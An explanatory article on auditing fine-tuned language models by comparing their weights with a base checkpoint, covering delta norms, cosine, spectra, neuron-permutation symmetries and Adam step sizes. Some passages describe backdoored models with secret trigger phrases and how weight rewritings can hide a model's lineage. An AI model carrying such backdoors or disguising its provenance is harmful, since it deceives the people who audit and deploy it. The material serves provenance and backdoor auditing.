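# Per-layer weight changes in fine-tuned language models

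## Base models, fine-tunes and the difference between their weights

A large language model is stored as a collection of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and a saved copy of them is a checkpoint. For a new purpose, developers usually train an existing checkpoint further, on data such as customer-service dialogues, medical text or Python code, rather than train a model from scratch. The checkpoint that a publisher names as the starting point is the base model, and any checkpoint produced from it by further training is a derivative. Most of this further training is commonly called "fine-tuning", and a derivative is often called a "fine-tune".

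A fine-tuned model normally keeps the architecture of its base model, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and anyone with both files can subtract one set of weights from the other. The difference shows how fine-tuning changed each weight. Computing it doesn't require running the model or having access to the training data, which publishers often withhold.

### What a checkpoint contains

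Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position on its own. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output head turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token according to those scores.

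Attention uses four matrices. The query and key projections produce vectors whose similarity determines how strongly one position draws on another, the value projection produces the content that passes between them, and the output projection adds the result to the residual stream. In most current models the MLP has three matrices. The gate and up projections each expand the vector to a much larger set of hidden neurons, the model multiplies the two results, and the down projection brings the product back to the original width. Normalization steps between these parts rescale the vectors, and each step has a learned gain for every coordinate.

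The role of a matrix in its layer is its module type. Checkpoint files use a fairly standard set of names for these roles:

| Module type | Name in the file | Shape in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | embed_tokens | 128,256 × 4,096 |
| Query projection | q_proj | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Key projection | k_proj | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| Value projection | v_proj | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| Output projection | o_proj | 4,096 × 4,096 |
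| Gate projection | gate_proj | 14,336 × 4,096 |
| Up projection | up_proj | 14,336 × 4,096 |
| Down projection | down_proj | 4,096 × 14,336 |
| Normalization gains | input_layernorm, post_attention_layernorm | 4,096 each |
| Output head | lm_head | 128,256 × 4,096 |

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with seven matrices and two gain vectors. With the embeddings, a final gain vector and the output head, it has 291 tensors (stored matrices or vectors). Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, also counts 291, and counts 339 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has fewer layers but adds small bias vectors to its query, key and value projections. The MLP matrices hold about 70 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's weights. Some models differ from this scheme in ways that matter for subtraction. Google's Gemma 3 uses the same matrix for the embeddings and the output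 head, so a change to one is a change to the other.

### Kinds of further training

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to predict each answer token by token. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, or at least every weight in the transformer layers.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrices and trains a small addition to some of them. For a matrix W, the addition is (α/r)·BA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, r (the rank) is the narrow dimension they share, and α is a fixed scaling constant. With r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, applied rank-8 LoRA to the four attention projections of OLMo-1B,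 training 0.16 percent of its parameters. Library defaults are similar. For example, PyTorch's *lora_llama3_1_70b* builder sets the rank to 8 and doesn't apply LoRA to the MLP unless the user specifies it. A publisher can release A and B separately as an adapter, or add their scaled product to W and release a full checkpoint that looks like any other.

Continued pretraining trains a pretrained model further on a large new body of text in some language or field, with the same objective of predicting the next token. Qwen2.5-Coder's developers, for example, started from the general Qwen2.5 base and trained it on a corpus of mostly code.

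The remaining methods work from judgments about the model's output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally PPO, then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher reward, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. Minimizing its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with unit tests, and the reward depends on whether the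 attempt passes.

LoRA restricts which numbers may change, while SFT, DPO and the rest are objectives, so a developer can run DPO with LoRA. Developers also apply several objectives in sequence. The Instruct version of Olmo 3, an open model family, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compares each of these stages with the checkpoint immediately before it. This choice of baseline matters because a released DPO stage typically changes the weights by between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of their overall size, while an SFT stage changes them by about a tenth. Subtracting the original pretrained model from the finished one gives the sum of all the stages, in which the SFT change is much larger than the others.

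### The weight delta and the delta profile

The weight delta of a matrix, written ΔW, is the derivative's version of it minus the base model's version. Take a toy matrix before and after training:

$$W_{\text{base}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&-0.20\\0.10&0.40\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{\text{tuned}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.51&-0.20\\0.10&0.38\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&-0.02\end{pmatrix}$$

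Fine-tuning changed two of the four entries. For the input vector (1, 2), the base matrix gives (0.10, 0.90) and the tuned one gives (0.11, 0.86). The outputs differ by (0.01, −0.04), which is also the result of applying ΔW directly to (1, 2). *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts from this identity, in which ΔW accounts for the whole change in a matrix's output for a given input. In a full model, the identity holds only for one matrix at a time. Once the first layer has changed, the second also receives different inputs, and the effects compound in ways that can't be seen in any single delta.

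A real delta has as many entries as the model has weights, so an auditor reduces each matrix to one or a few numbers. One option is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the toy matrix, this is 0.022 for the delta and 0.678 for the base matrix, a change of about 3.3 percent. A delta profile is a table of such measures with a cell for each layer and module type. For the projections of Llama-3.1-8B, it has 32 rows and seven columns, or 224 cells per measure. A reader can quickly see whether change is concentrated in late layers, in the value projections, or nowhere in particular.

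*Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports weight changes for 435 components of a model after continued pretraining and again after SFT. After continued pretraining, the median change from the base model was 0.891 and the maximum was 28.6, both measured as unscaled norms. The embeddings and output head changed most, followed by the gate projections of middle and late layers. This ranking may partly reflect matrix size, since an unscaled norm grows with the number of entries and the embedding matrix is usually the largest in the model.

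Research groups use different conventions for measuring per-layer weight changes. Wang averages over all the tensors in a layer and reports one figure per layer. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the embeddings, output head and normalization weights. Two profiles are comparable only if they follow the same convention.

### The auditing question

A checkpoint's page may describe it as an ordinary fine-tune of a well-known base model, made by a certain method for a certain purpose. Someone who downloads the checkpoint may want to know whether its weights fit that description.

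A model's description is weak evidence of which base model it came from. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, the base model is a field in the model card, the file that describes a model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the uploader fills in this field and can also state how the new model relates to the base; otherwise, the site infers whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge of several models or a quantized (compressed) copy. Li and colleagues warn that such metadata may be incomplete, inconsistent or missing. There is also a lot of it to take on trust, since Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 downloadable fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B alone in July 2025.

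The question came up publicly in September 2024, when the entrepreneur Matt Shumer released Reflection 70B and presented it as a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B and the best open model in the world. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) reports that outside evaluators failed to reproduce the advertised scores. Users also doubted the model's lineage. In *Weight diff visualization*, the Hugging Face user yumemio passed on a report that the original upload derived from the earlier Llama 3, and asked for a plot of the weight differences. Another user, leafspark, compared the first ten layers of a later upload with both candidates and concluded that it seemed to be a LoRA trained on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as its model card stated.

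This check was sensible but limited. It covered only ten of the 80 layers, the user judged the plot's colors by eye, and the plot included no other fine-tunes for comparison. It also provided no evidence about the benchmark scores, which were the larger part of the dispute.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file's bytes, and software distributors routinely use hashes to confirm that a download is the file they published. Comparing hashes is a simpler test, but it shows only whether two files are the same. On the page for *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B-GGUF*, a converted copy of the model, leafspark reports that a checkpoint released as the product of three passes over the training data was identical to an earlier upload from two passes. Matching hashes would support that finding.

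A fine-tune is expected to differ from its base, and comparing hashes shows only whether two files differ, not how much or where. Hashing each tensor separately hardly helps, because a legitimate full fine-tune changes almost every tensor. Wang found no byte-identical tensors between the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Converting a model to another number format also changes the bytes, without any training. A hash mismatch therefore can't distinguish a legitimate derivative from a derivative of another base or a tampered checkpoint.

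Determining whether one model was fine-tuned from another requires measuring how similar they are and knowing how similar unrelated models usually are. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares the outputs of two models. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model close to its parent, but no fixed level of agreement proves descent, so the test checks whether the suspect model agrees with its claimed parent more than unrelated control models do.

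In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) calls the corresponding problem for weights "update review". A team has a base model it trusts, a fine-tuned version from a supplier, and a few sentences saying what the fine-tuning was meant to change. To see what ordinary change looks like, the team also fine-tunes the base on its own clean data, producing reference fine-tunes. In Bulut's experiments, these shared the task type and training settings of the models under review. A person who downloads a stranger's checkpoint may know neither, which makes a fair reference harder to build.

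Bulut's question is also harder to answer than the one about Reflection. A checkpoint can come from the named base by the named method and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. A delta profile gives much more direct evidence about whether a checkpoint matches its stated lineage than about whether it is free of unwanted behavior.

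### A change in weights is not yet a change in behavior

The numbers in a profile measure how much the weight matrices changed, which may not correspond at all to how much the model's behavior changed.

Wang shows that subtracting one model's weights from another's can give a very large delta even when the two models function the same way. The hidden neurons of an MLP have no natural order, so one can shuffle them without changing the layer's outputs, provided the rows of the gate and up projections and the columns of the down projection all follow the same shuffle. Wang did this to one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 8,960 such neurons, and the layer's outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. The cosine similarity between its MLP weights and those of the instruct version, a score on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, fell from about 1.000 to about 0.002. Plain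 subtraction works on ordinary fine-tunes because fine-tuning does not reorder neurons.

A few weights can have a very large effect on a language model. When Subramanian and colleagues set to zero a few weights in OLMo-1B that earlier research had identified, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose 3,663-fold. Averages over whole matrices can easily hide a change to a few weights out of more than a billion. A weight's size doesn't show how much it matters either. In five other models, the researchers chose weights by magnitude alone, and setting those to zero had no measurable effect.

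Shiromani measures the gap in real training runs using leverage, which is the shift in a model's next-token probabilities along a given weight delta, divided by the shift that a random change of the same size would cause. Stretches of pretraining scored about 1, no more than a random change. The SFT stages scored a little over 5, the reinforcement learning stages between roughly 400 and 1,500, and the DPO stages between 378 and 22,570. A cell of "0.1 percent" can therefore correspond to a barely noticeable shift in the model's predictions or a drastic one, depending on the training that produced it.

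It is even harder to tell what a behavior is about from the size and rank of the weight changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call weight differences "not generally interpretable", and their experiments illustrate why. They made 4,760 LoRA deltas of rank 1, the smallest rank possible, each of which gave a model a hidden favorite topic that it brought up only in response to a trigger. For example, one version of Qwen3-8B brought up the NBA only if the message opened with a code beginning with 432. The deltas shared a rank and a general recipe but differed in topic and trigger, neither of which would appear in a table of sizes and ranks.

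## Measures for comparing two weight matrices

Any summary of a weight delta loses information, and two measures of the same delta can give very different results. A reader of a delta profile therefore needs to know how each measure works and which changes it can't detect.

### Lining up the two checkpoints

A comparison script pairs tensors by name and checks that their shapes match. Most mismatches have harmless causes. Microsoft's Phi-3, for example, stores the query, key and value projections as one tall matrix and the gate and up projections as another, so the script has to split them at the right rows to report each projection separately. If the embeddings and the output head are the same matrix, the script should count it once. If the developer added tokens to the vocabulary, the script can compare only the rows that both embedding matrices share.

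For a LoRA adapter released on its own, the script computes (α/r)BA, which equals ΔW. Comparing the factors A and B directly would be a mistake because they aren't unique. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged for any invertible r × r matrix G.

The script should also convert both checkpoints to 32-bit floats, as Wang did. The 16-bit bf16 format keeps eight significant bits, so a running total in bf16 stops growing once it exceeds 512 times the next term. A sum of the squares of the 16.8 million entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would stop growing almost immediately.

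A less obvious error is to subtract the wrong base model. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B with the main revision of its published base model and found a cosine similarity of 0.00 across all 112 matrices. The two checkpoints didn't share an initialization. The base model's page also offers intermediate checkpoints as separate branches. The last one from the third mid-training run gave a cosine similarity of 0.995, so Altaf took it as the real starting point.

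### The size of the change

The Frobenius norm treats a matrix as one long list of numbers and takes its length:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Delta W_{ij}^2}$$

A query projection in Llama-3.1-8B is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. If its base weights have mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, and the entries of the delta have standard deviation 0.0003, the base matrix has a norm of 0.02 × 4,096 = 81.9 and the delta has a norm of 1.23. The zero mean is realistic, since *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) found that the weights of large models closely follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero.

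The absolute norm is easy to combine across matrices because the squared norms add. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines the norms for the four attention projections in each layer this way. But the absolute norm grows with matrix size. The key projection of Llama-3.1-8B has a quarter as many entries as the query projection, so the same change per weight gives half the norm.

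The root-mean-square change per weight removes this dependence:

$$\text{RMS}(\Delta W)=\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

for an m × n matrix. It is 0.0003 in the example. This figure is in the same units as the weights, so one can compare it directly with an optimizer's step size or with the spacing between numbers in the file format. But it takes no account of how large the weights were to begin with, and 0.0003 means much more for a typical weight of 0.001 than for one of 0.02.

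The relative norm divides by the norm of the base matrix:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_{\text{base}}\|_F}$$

Here ε is 1.23/81.9 = 0.015, which is also Wang's average for the change from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruct version. For most purposes ε is the best single measure of how large a change is, but it doesn't show how the change is arranged. Multiplying every weight by 1.015 gives an ε of 0.015, and so can adding random noise or making a strong change along a few directions.

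Averages of ε also depend on how the tensors are weighted. Wang gives every tensor in a layer equal weight, so in Llama-3.1-8B a gain vector with 4,096 entries counts as much as an MLP matrix with 58.7 million. Pooling the squared norms before dividing would make the large matrices dominate the average. Wang also reports two different means for Mistral-7B-v0.3, 0.006 in the main results and 0.016 in an appendix, although the appendix describes them as the same quantity.

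### Direction, counts and distributions

Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two matrices, again treated as long lists of numbers:

$$\cos(W_{\text{base}},W_{\text{tuned}})=\frac{\sum_{i,j}W_{\text{base},ij}\,W_{\text{tuned},ij}}{\|W_{\text{base}}\|_F\,\|W_{\text{tuned}}\|_F}$$

Cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling, so multiplying every weight by 1.015 or by 10 leaves it at 1. It is also insensitive to small changes. If the delta has relative norm ε and is uncorrelated with the base weights, the cosine is 1/√(1 + ε²), or roughly 1 − ε²/2, which is 0.9999 in the example. Four of the eight model pairs in Wang's main comparison have cosines of "0.999+", yet their mean relative norms range from 0.006 to 0.045. Cosine is much better for detecting a wrong base model than for ranking ordinary fine-tunes.

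The cosine does set a minimum for ε. Let θ be the angle between the base matrix w and the tuned matrix w′. On the line through the origin and w′, the point nearest to w is at a distance of ‖w‖ sin θ. Since w′ is itself on that line, it can't be any closer. Therefore, for any cosine of zero or more,

$$\|w'-w\|\ \ge\ \|w\|\sin\theta\quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon\ \ge\ \sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}$$

A negative cosine implies an ε above 1.

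The bound provides a quick check on published figures. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and its base, Wang reports a mean cosine of 0.637 and a mean ε of 0.831, which is above the minimum of 0.771 for that cosine. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the reported mean cosine is 0.704 and the mean ε is 0.358, but a single matrix with that cosine would need an ε of at least 0.710.

These figures are averages over many tensors, and the bound holds strictly only for a single tensor. If some tensors were unchanged and the rest were perpendicular to their originals, the mean ε could be as low as 1 minus the mean cosine, which is 0.296 for Coder-1.5B. Such a mixture is implausible but arithmetically possible. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the reported mean cosine of 0.526 gives a looser minimum of 0.474, but the reported mean ε is 0.469. The two figures can't both be right unless some tensors have negative cosines.

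The most likely explanation is that Wang used a different denominator. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang uses a "symmetric" ratio, and the numbers there are consistent with dividing by the sum of the two norms, which roughly halves the result. If the two matrices have equal norms, that formula gives 0.385 for Coder-1.5B and 0.487 for Math-1.5B, fairly close to the published values. If Wangـused it for those values too, the relative norms of these two models, as defined in this report, are about twice the published ones.

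Update sparsity is the share of stored weights that are identical in the two checkpoints:

$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{\#\{(i,j):\,W_{\text{tuned},ij}=W_{\text{base},ij}\}}{mn}$$

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a weight as unchanged if the two values differ by no more than a thousandth of the larger one. Distinct bf16 values always differ by more than 1/256 of their size, so for bf16 files this test is the same as exact equality. A fixed absolute cutoff gives different counts, and the difference matters most for reinforcement learning. Sparsity does not measure the size of changes, so a weight that moved by the smallest possible step counts the same as one that changed sign.

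The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares the distributions of the weights. If F(x) is the share of weights at or below x, the statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D=\sup_x\,|F_{\text{base}}(x)-F_{\text{tuned}}(x)|$$

*You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to features of generated text and notes that the test responds to differences in mean, spread or shape. *KS-Lottery* (2024) uses it to compare each token's embedding before and after fine-tuning. The test has a serious drawback for whole weight matrices because it ignores the position of each entry. Randomly shuffling all the entries would destroy the matrix's function but leave D at exactly zero.

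It can also miss ordinary fine-tuning. In the example, an independent delta widens the spread of the weights only from 0.02 to 0.020002, which gives a D of about 0.00003. With 16.8 million weights in each sample, the standard test rejects equality at the 5 percent level only if D is at least about 0.0005. The test would miss the change even though nearly every weight had changed.

### Singular values and rank

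None of these measures show whether the changes to different weights are coordinated. The singular value decomposition does. Its building block is a rank-one matrix, a column vector u multiplied by a row vector vᵀ. For an input x, this matrix measures how strongly x matches v and returns u scaled by the result. Any matrix is a sum of such parts:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r\ge 0$$

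where r is the smaller dimension of the matrix. The vectors vᵢ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the uᵢ. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, describe each term as a route from an input pattern to an output pattern, with the singular value σᵢ as its strength. The largest, σ₁, is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so each direction has a share of the total, usually called its energy:

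$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

Three summaries of the spectrum are common:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}=\frac{1}{p_1},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big),\qquad E_k=\sum_{i\le k}p_i$$

E_k is the share of energy in the top k directions. In the effective rank, qᵢ is either σᵢ divided by the sum of the singular values (Altaf) or the energy share pᵢ (Zhao and colleagues, for matrices of hidden states).

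The choice of measure matters even for the two-by-two delta of the previous section, whose nonzero entries were 0.01 and −0.02. Its singular values are 0.02 and 0.01, so the stronger direction has 80 percent of the energy. The stable rank is 1.25. The effective rank is 1.89 when computed from the singular values and 1.65 when computed from their squares.

Ordinary rank, the number of nonzero singular values, is of little use here because even slight noise makes all of them nonzero. Stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and, as *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes, varies continuously with the matrix, so a little noise changes it only a little. But it depends only on the sum of the squared singular values and the largest singular value, so a single outlier can lower it sharply. It also lacks some properties of ordinary rank. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic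 Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that part of a matrix can have a higher stable rank than the whole, so the value for a fused query-key-value matrix can't stand in for the values of its three parts.

Effective rank responds more to the long tail of weak directions, and E_k depends on the chosen k. If all the nonzero singular values are equal, stable rank and both effective ranks give the true rank, a property that *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes for a wider family of such measures. They diverge when the strengths are unequal, as in real deltas. Altaf applied five measures to the same SFT delta of Qwen2.5-0.5B and to the difference between two random initializations of that model. Each value below is a fraction of the maximum possible rank, averaged over 168 matrices:

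| Measure | What it computes | SFT delta | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | singular values at least 1% of the largest | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| Effective rank | entropy formula, from singular values | 0.816 | 0.928 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with E_k ≥ 0.9 | 0.541 | 0.716 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 0.381 | 0.754 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 0.097 | 0.436 |

The delta is nearly indistinguishable from noise when measured by the threshold count, but 4.5 times more concentrated than noise when measured by stable rank. Both results are correct because the delta has a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones, which the two measures weight very differently.

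Effective rank and stable rank can order deltas differently. In *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning on one task gave a delta with an effective rank of 778 and a stable rank of 44.6, while another task gave 730 and 70.4. The first delta is more spread out by effective rank but less so by stable rank.

These measures need to be computed on the delta rather than on the whole tuned matrix, because the base weights are so much larger than the delta that they largely determine the result for the whole matrix. In the same paper, the effective rank of the whole matrices changed by at most 0.19 percent after fine-tuning, whether by LoRA or by full training.

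### A random matrix as the reference

A stable rank of 300 might be high or low. To interpret it, one needs the value for a matrix of the same shape with no structure at all. If the entries of an m × n matrix are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation s, the squared Frobenius norm is about mns². The largest singular value is on average at most (√m + √n)s, a result stated in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010), and in large matrices it comes very close to that limit. Dividing gives

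$$\text{stable rank}\approx\frac{mn\,s^2}{(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2s^2}=\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2}$$

The standard deviation cancels, so the reference value depends only on the matrix's shape. For a square matrix, it is a quarter of the width, or 1,024 for a width of 4,096. In Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 455 for the key and value projections and about 1,740 for the three MLP matrices, so raw stable ranks from different module types aren't comparable. Altaf checked the formula against pairs of random initializations and found it accurate to within 0.01 of the maximum rank for every matrix shape in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

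Now compare two possible deltas for the running example. One is pure noise, and the other has rank 16, as a LoRA of that rank would, with its energy divided equally among 16 directions:

| | Random delta | Rank-16 delta |
|---|---|---|
| RMS change per weight | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Relative norm ε | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Cosine of base and tuned matrix | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Largest singular value | 0.038 | 0.307 |
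| Stable rank | about 1,024 | 16 |
| Energy in top 16 directions | about 1.5% | 100% |

The cosines hold only if neither delta is correlated with the base weights. The measures of size and direction don't distinguish these deltas, but their spectra clearly differ. A rank-16 matrix has a stable rank of at most 16, and less if its nonzero singular values are unequal. The spectrum also affects how far each delta can shift the output. For an input of length 1, the maximum shift is 0.038 for the random delta and eight times that for the rank-16 delta.

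A stable rank far below the random reference shows that a delta has structure, but not where the structure came from. When Altaf subtracted the wrong OLMo 2 base, the result had a stable rank of 0.077 of the maximum, compared with 0.080 for the genuine SFT delta and 0.336 for noise. By this measure, the difference between two unrelated models looked like an ordinary fine-tune. Catching the error also required computing the cosine.

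### Angles between subspaces

The measures so far describe the delta by itself. A related question is whether fine-tuning turned the strongest directions of the base matrix. Put the top k output vectors of the base matrix side by side in a matrix U₀, and those of the tuned matrix in U₊. The principal angles between the two subspaces come from the singular values of their product:

$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i\big(U_{0}^{\top}U_{+}\big),\qquad i=1,\dots,k$$

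If every angle is zero, the top k directions span the same subspace as before. An angle near 90 degrees means that some leading direction of the tuned matrix is nearly orthogonal to the top k directions of the base. Some LoRA runs produce single vectors like this, called intruder dimensions. The input vectors give a second set of angles in the same way.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues pair these angles with spectrum drift, the change in the list of singular values:

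$$\text{drift}=\frac{\|\sigma(W_{\text{tuned}})-\sigma(W_{\text{base}})\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_{\text{base}})\|_2}$$

Drift can never exceed ε, so a small delta guarantees a small drift. But drift can be small even when the delta is large, because a matrix can keep all its singular values while all its singular vectors rotate.

Angles are harder to interpret because they depend on the gap between neighboring singular values. A classical result, Wedin's theorem, limits the sine of the largest angle to roughly

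$$\sin\theta_{\max}\ \lesssim\ \frac{\sigma_1(\Delta W)}{\sigma_k(W_{\text{base}})-\sigma_{k+1}(W_{\text{base}})}$$

The random delta above has a largest singular value of 0.038. If the base matrix has a gap of 1 after its kth singular value, this delta can turn the top k subspace by only about 2 degrees. If the gap is 0.02, the theorem gives no bound, and a harmless delta can rotate the subspace a long way by swapping two directions with nearly equal singular values. Using the same k in every layer risks measuring these misleading rotations, so k should fall at a clear gap.

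### Different weights, same function

Many settings of a transformer's weights compute exactly the same function, yet most of the measures above show a difference between them. The simplest case is Wang's shuffle of MLP neurons, which left the function unchanged but lowered the cosine from about 1.000 to about 0.002. For matrices of equal norm, a cosine that low gives an ε of about 1.41, the value expected for two unrelated matrices.

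Reordering the attention heads also leaves a layer's output unchanged, because the layer adds up what the heads produce. Each head has its own rows in the query, key and value projections and its own columns in the output projection, and these must move together. Query heads that share a key and value head must move as a group. Wang reordered the heads in one layer of each of three models, and the mean cosine of the attention weights dropped from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

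Weights can be rescaled without changing the model's outputs, by multiplying one coordinate of a normalization gain by c and dividing the matching column of the query, key and value projections by c. Wang did this with random factors between 0.5 and 2. The mean cosine fell only to between 0.94 and 0.97, while the symmetric ratio rose by a factor of 7 to 23. The same rescaling would therefore look like a drastic change if only the ratio were checked, but might go undetected if the only check were a loose cosine threshold.

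Kim describes similar offsetting changes in paired matrices: a head's query projection can grow by a factor c while its key projection shrinks by the same factor, and the same applies to the value and output projections and to the up and down projections. The value and output projections also allow a broader change. According to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), one can multiply a head's value projection by any invertible matrix and its output projection by that matrix's inverse. Queries and keys have a comparable symmetry, but rotary position encoding, which most current models use to mark word order, restricts it.

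These rewritings can hide a model's origin, but they also have other uses. Kim notes that some quantization tools even out the ranges of weights in adjacent layers, and that some pruning tools rotate a model's internal representation before deleting rows and columns. In eight public checkpoints, Kim found that balancing the norms of paired projections would take scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Scaling a whole matrix by 0.837 gives an ε of 0.163 without any training, more than ten times the ε of the running example.

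Ordinary fine-tuning keeps neurons in their original order because of how training works. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, express the underlying property as an equation. If A is the training procedure and π a permutation of the hidden neurons, then

$$\pi(A(\theta))=A(\pi(\theta))$$

With standard optimizers such as SGD and Adam, shuffling the neurons before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards, because the optimizer applies the same rule to every neuron regardless of position. Each neuron therefore moves away from its base weights in small steps. For two neurons to trade places, each would have to move all the way to the other's base weights. If their weight vectors are unrelated and of equal length, that distance is about 1.41 times their length, or 94 times the typical movement at an ε of 0.015.

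The rows of related models' up projections stay aligned even after very long training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues matched each row of one model's up projections to the most similar row of the other's, then tested whether the matches followed the original row order. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

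If someone has shuffled the neurons after training, an auditor can use the same matching to pair the rows by similarity, restore their order and then subtract as usual. Another approach is to compare quantities that the rewriting can't change. The product of the down and up projections, for example, stays the same when MLP neurons are shuffled or reciprocally scaled. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) bases its test of shared ancestry on such products, and the test's score did not change under rewritings that weakened or defeated plain weight comparisons. A match on these products shows that two checkpoints are related, but an auditor still has to restore the original order and scale to compute a delta profile.

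## How the optimizer and number format set the size of a change

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased. An optimizer then uses the gradient to change each weight. Most developers fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, and with these optimizers the size of a step hardly depends on the training data.

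### One Adam step

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, which gives m̂ and v̂, and then changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_t=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\delta}$$

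Here η is the learning rate, which the developer chooses, and δ is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

At the first step, m̂ equals the gradient and v̂ equals its square, so the fraction is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by the learning rate, η. If η is 0.00001, weights with gradients of 0.3 and 0.0003 both move by 0.00001. Under plain gradient descent, the first weight would move a thousand times as far as the second.

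If the gradient keeps changing sign, positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v, and the steps get smaller. Steps can briefly exceed η when gradients suddenly grow, because v usually reacts more slowly than m. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that without weight decay a step is never larger than

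$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}$$

once training is well under way. This is 10η for PyTorch's default settings (0.9 and 0.999) and 1.41η for the settings 0.9 and 0.95, which the developers of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 used. Even the first limit is hard to approach. When the researchers gave Adam 100,000 near-zero gradients and then a run of large ones, the step peaked at 6.57η.

### From one step to a whole run

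If 1,000 steps of 0.00001 all go in the same direction, the weight moves by 0.01. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels and the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

$$0.00001\times\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.0003$$

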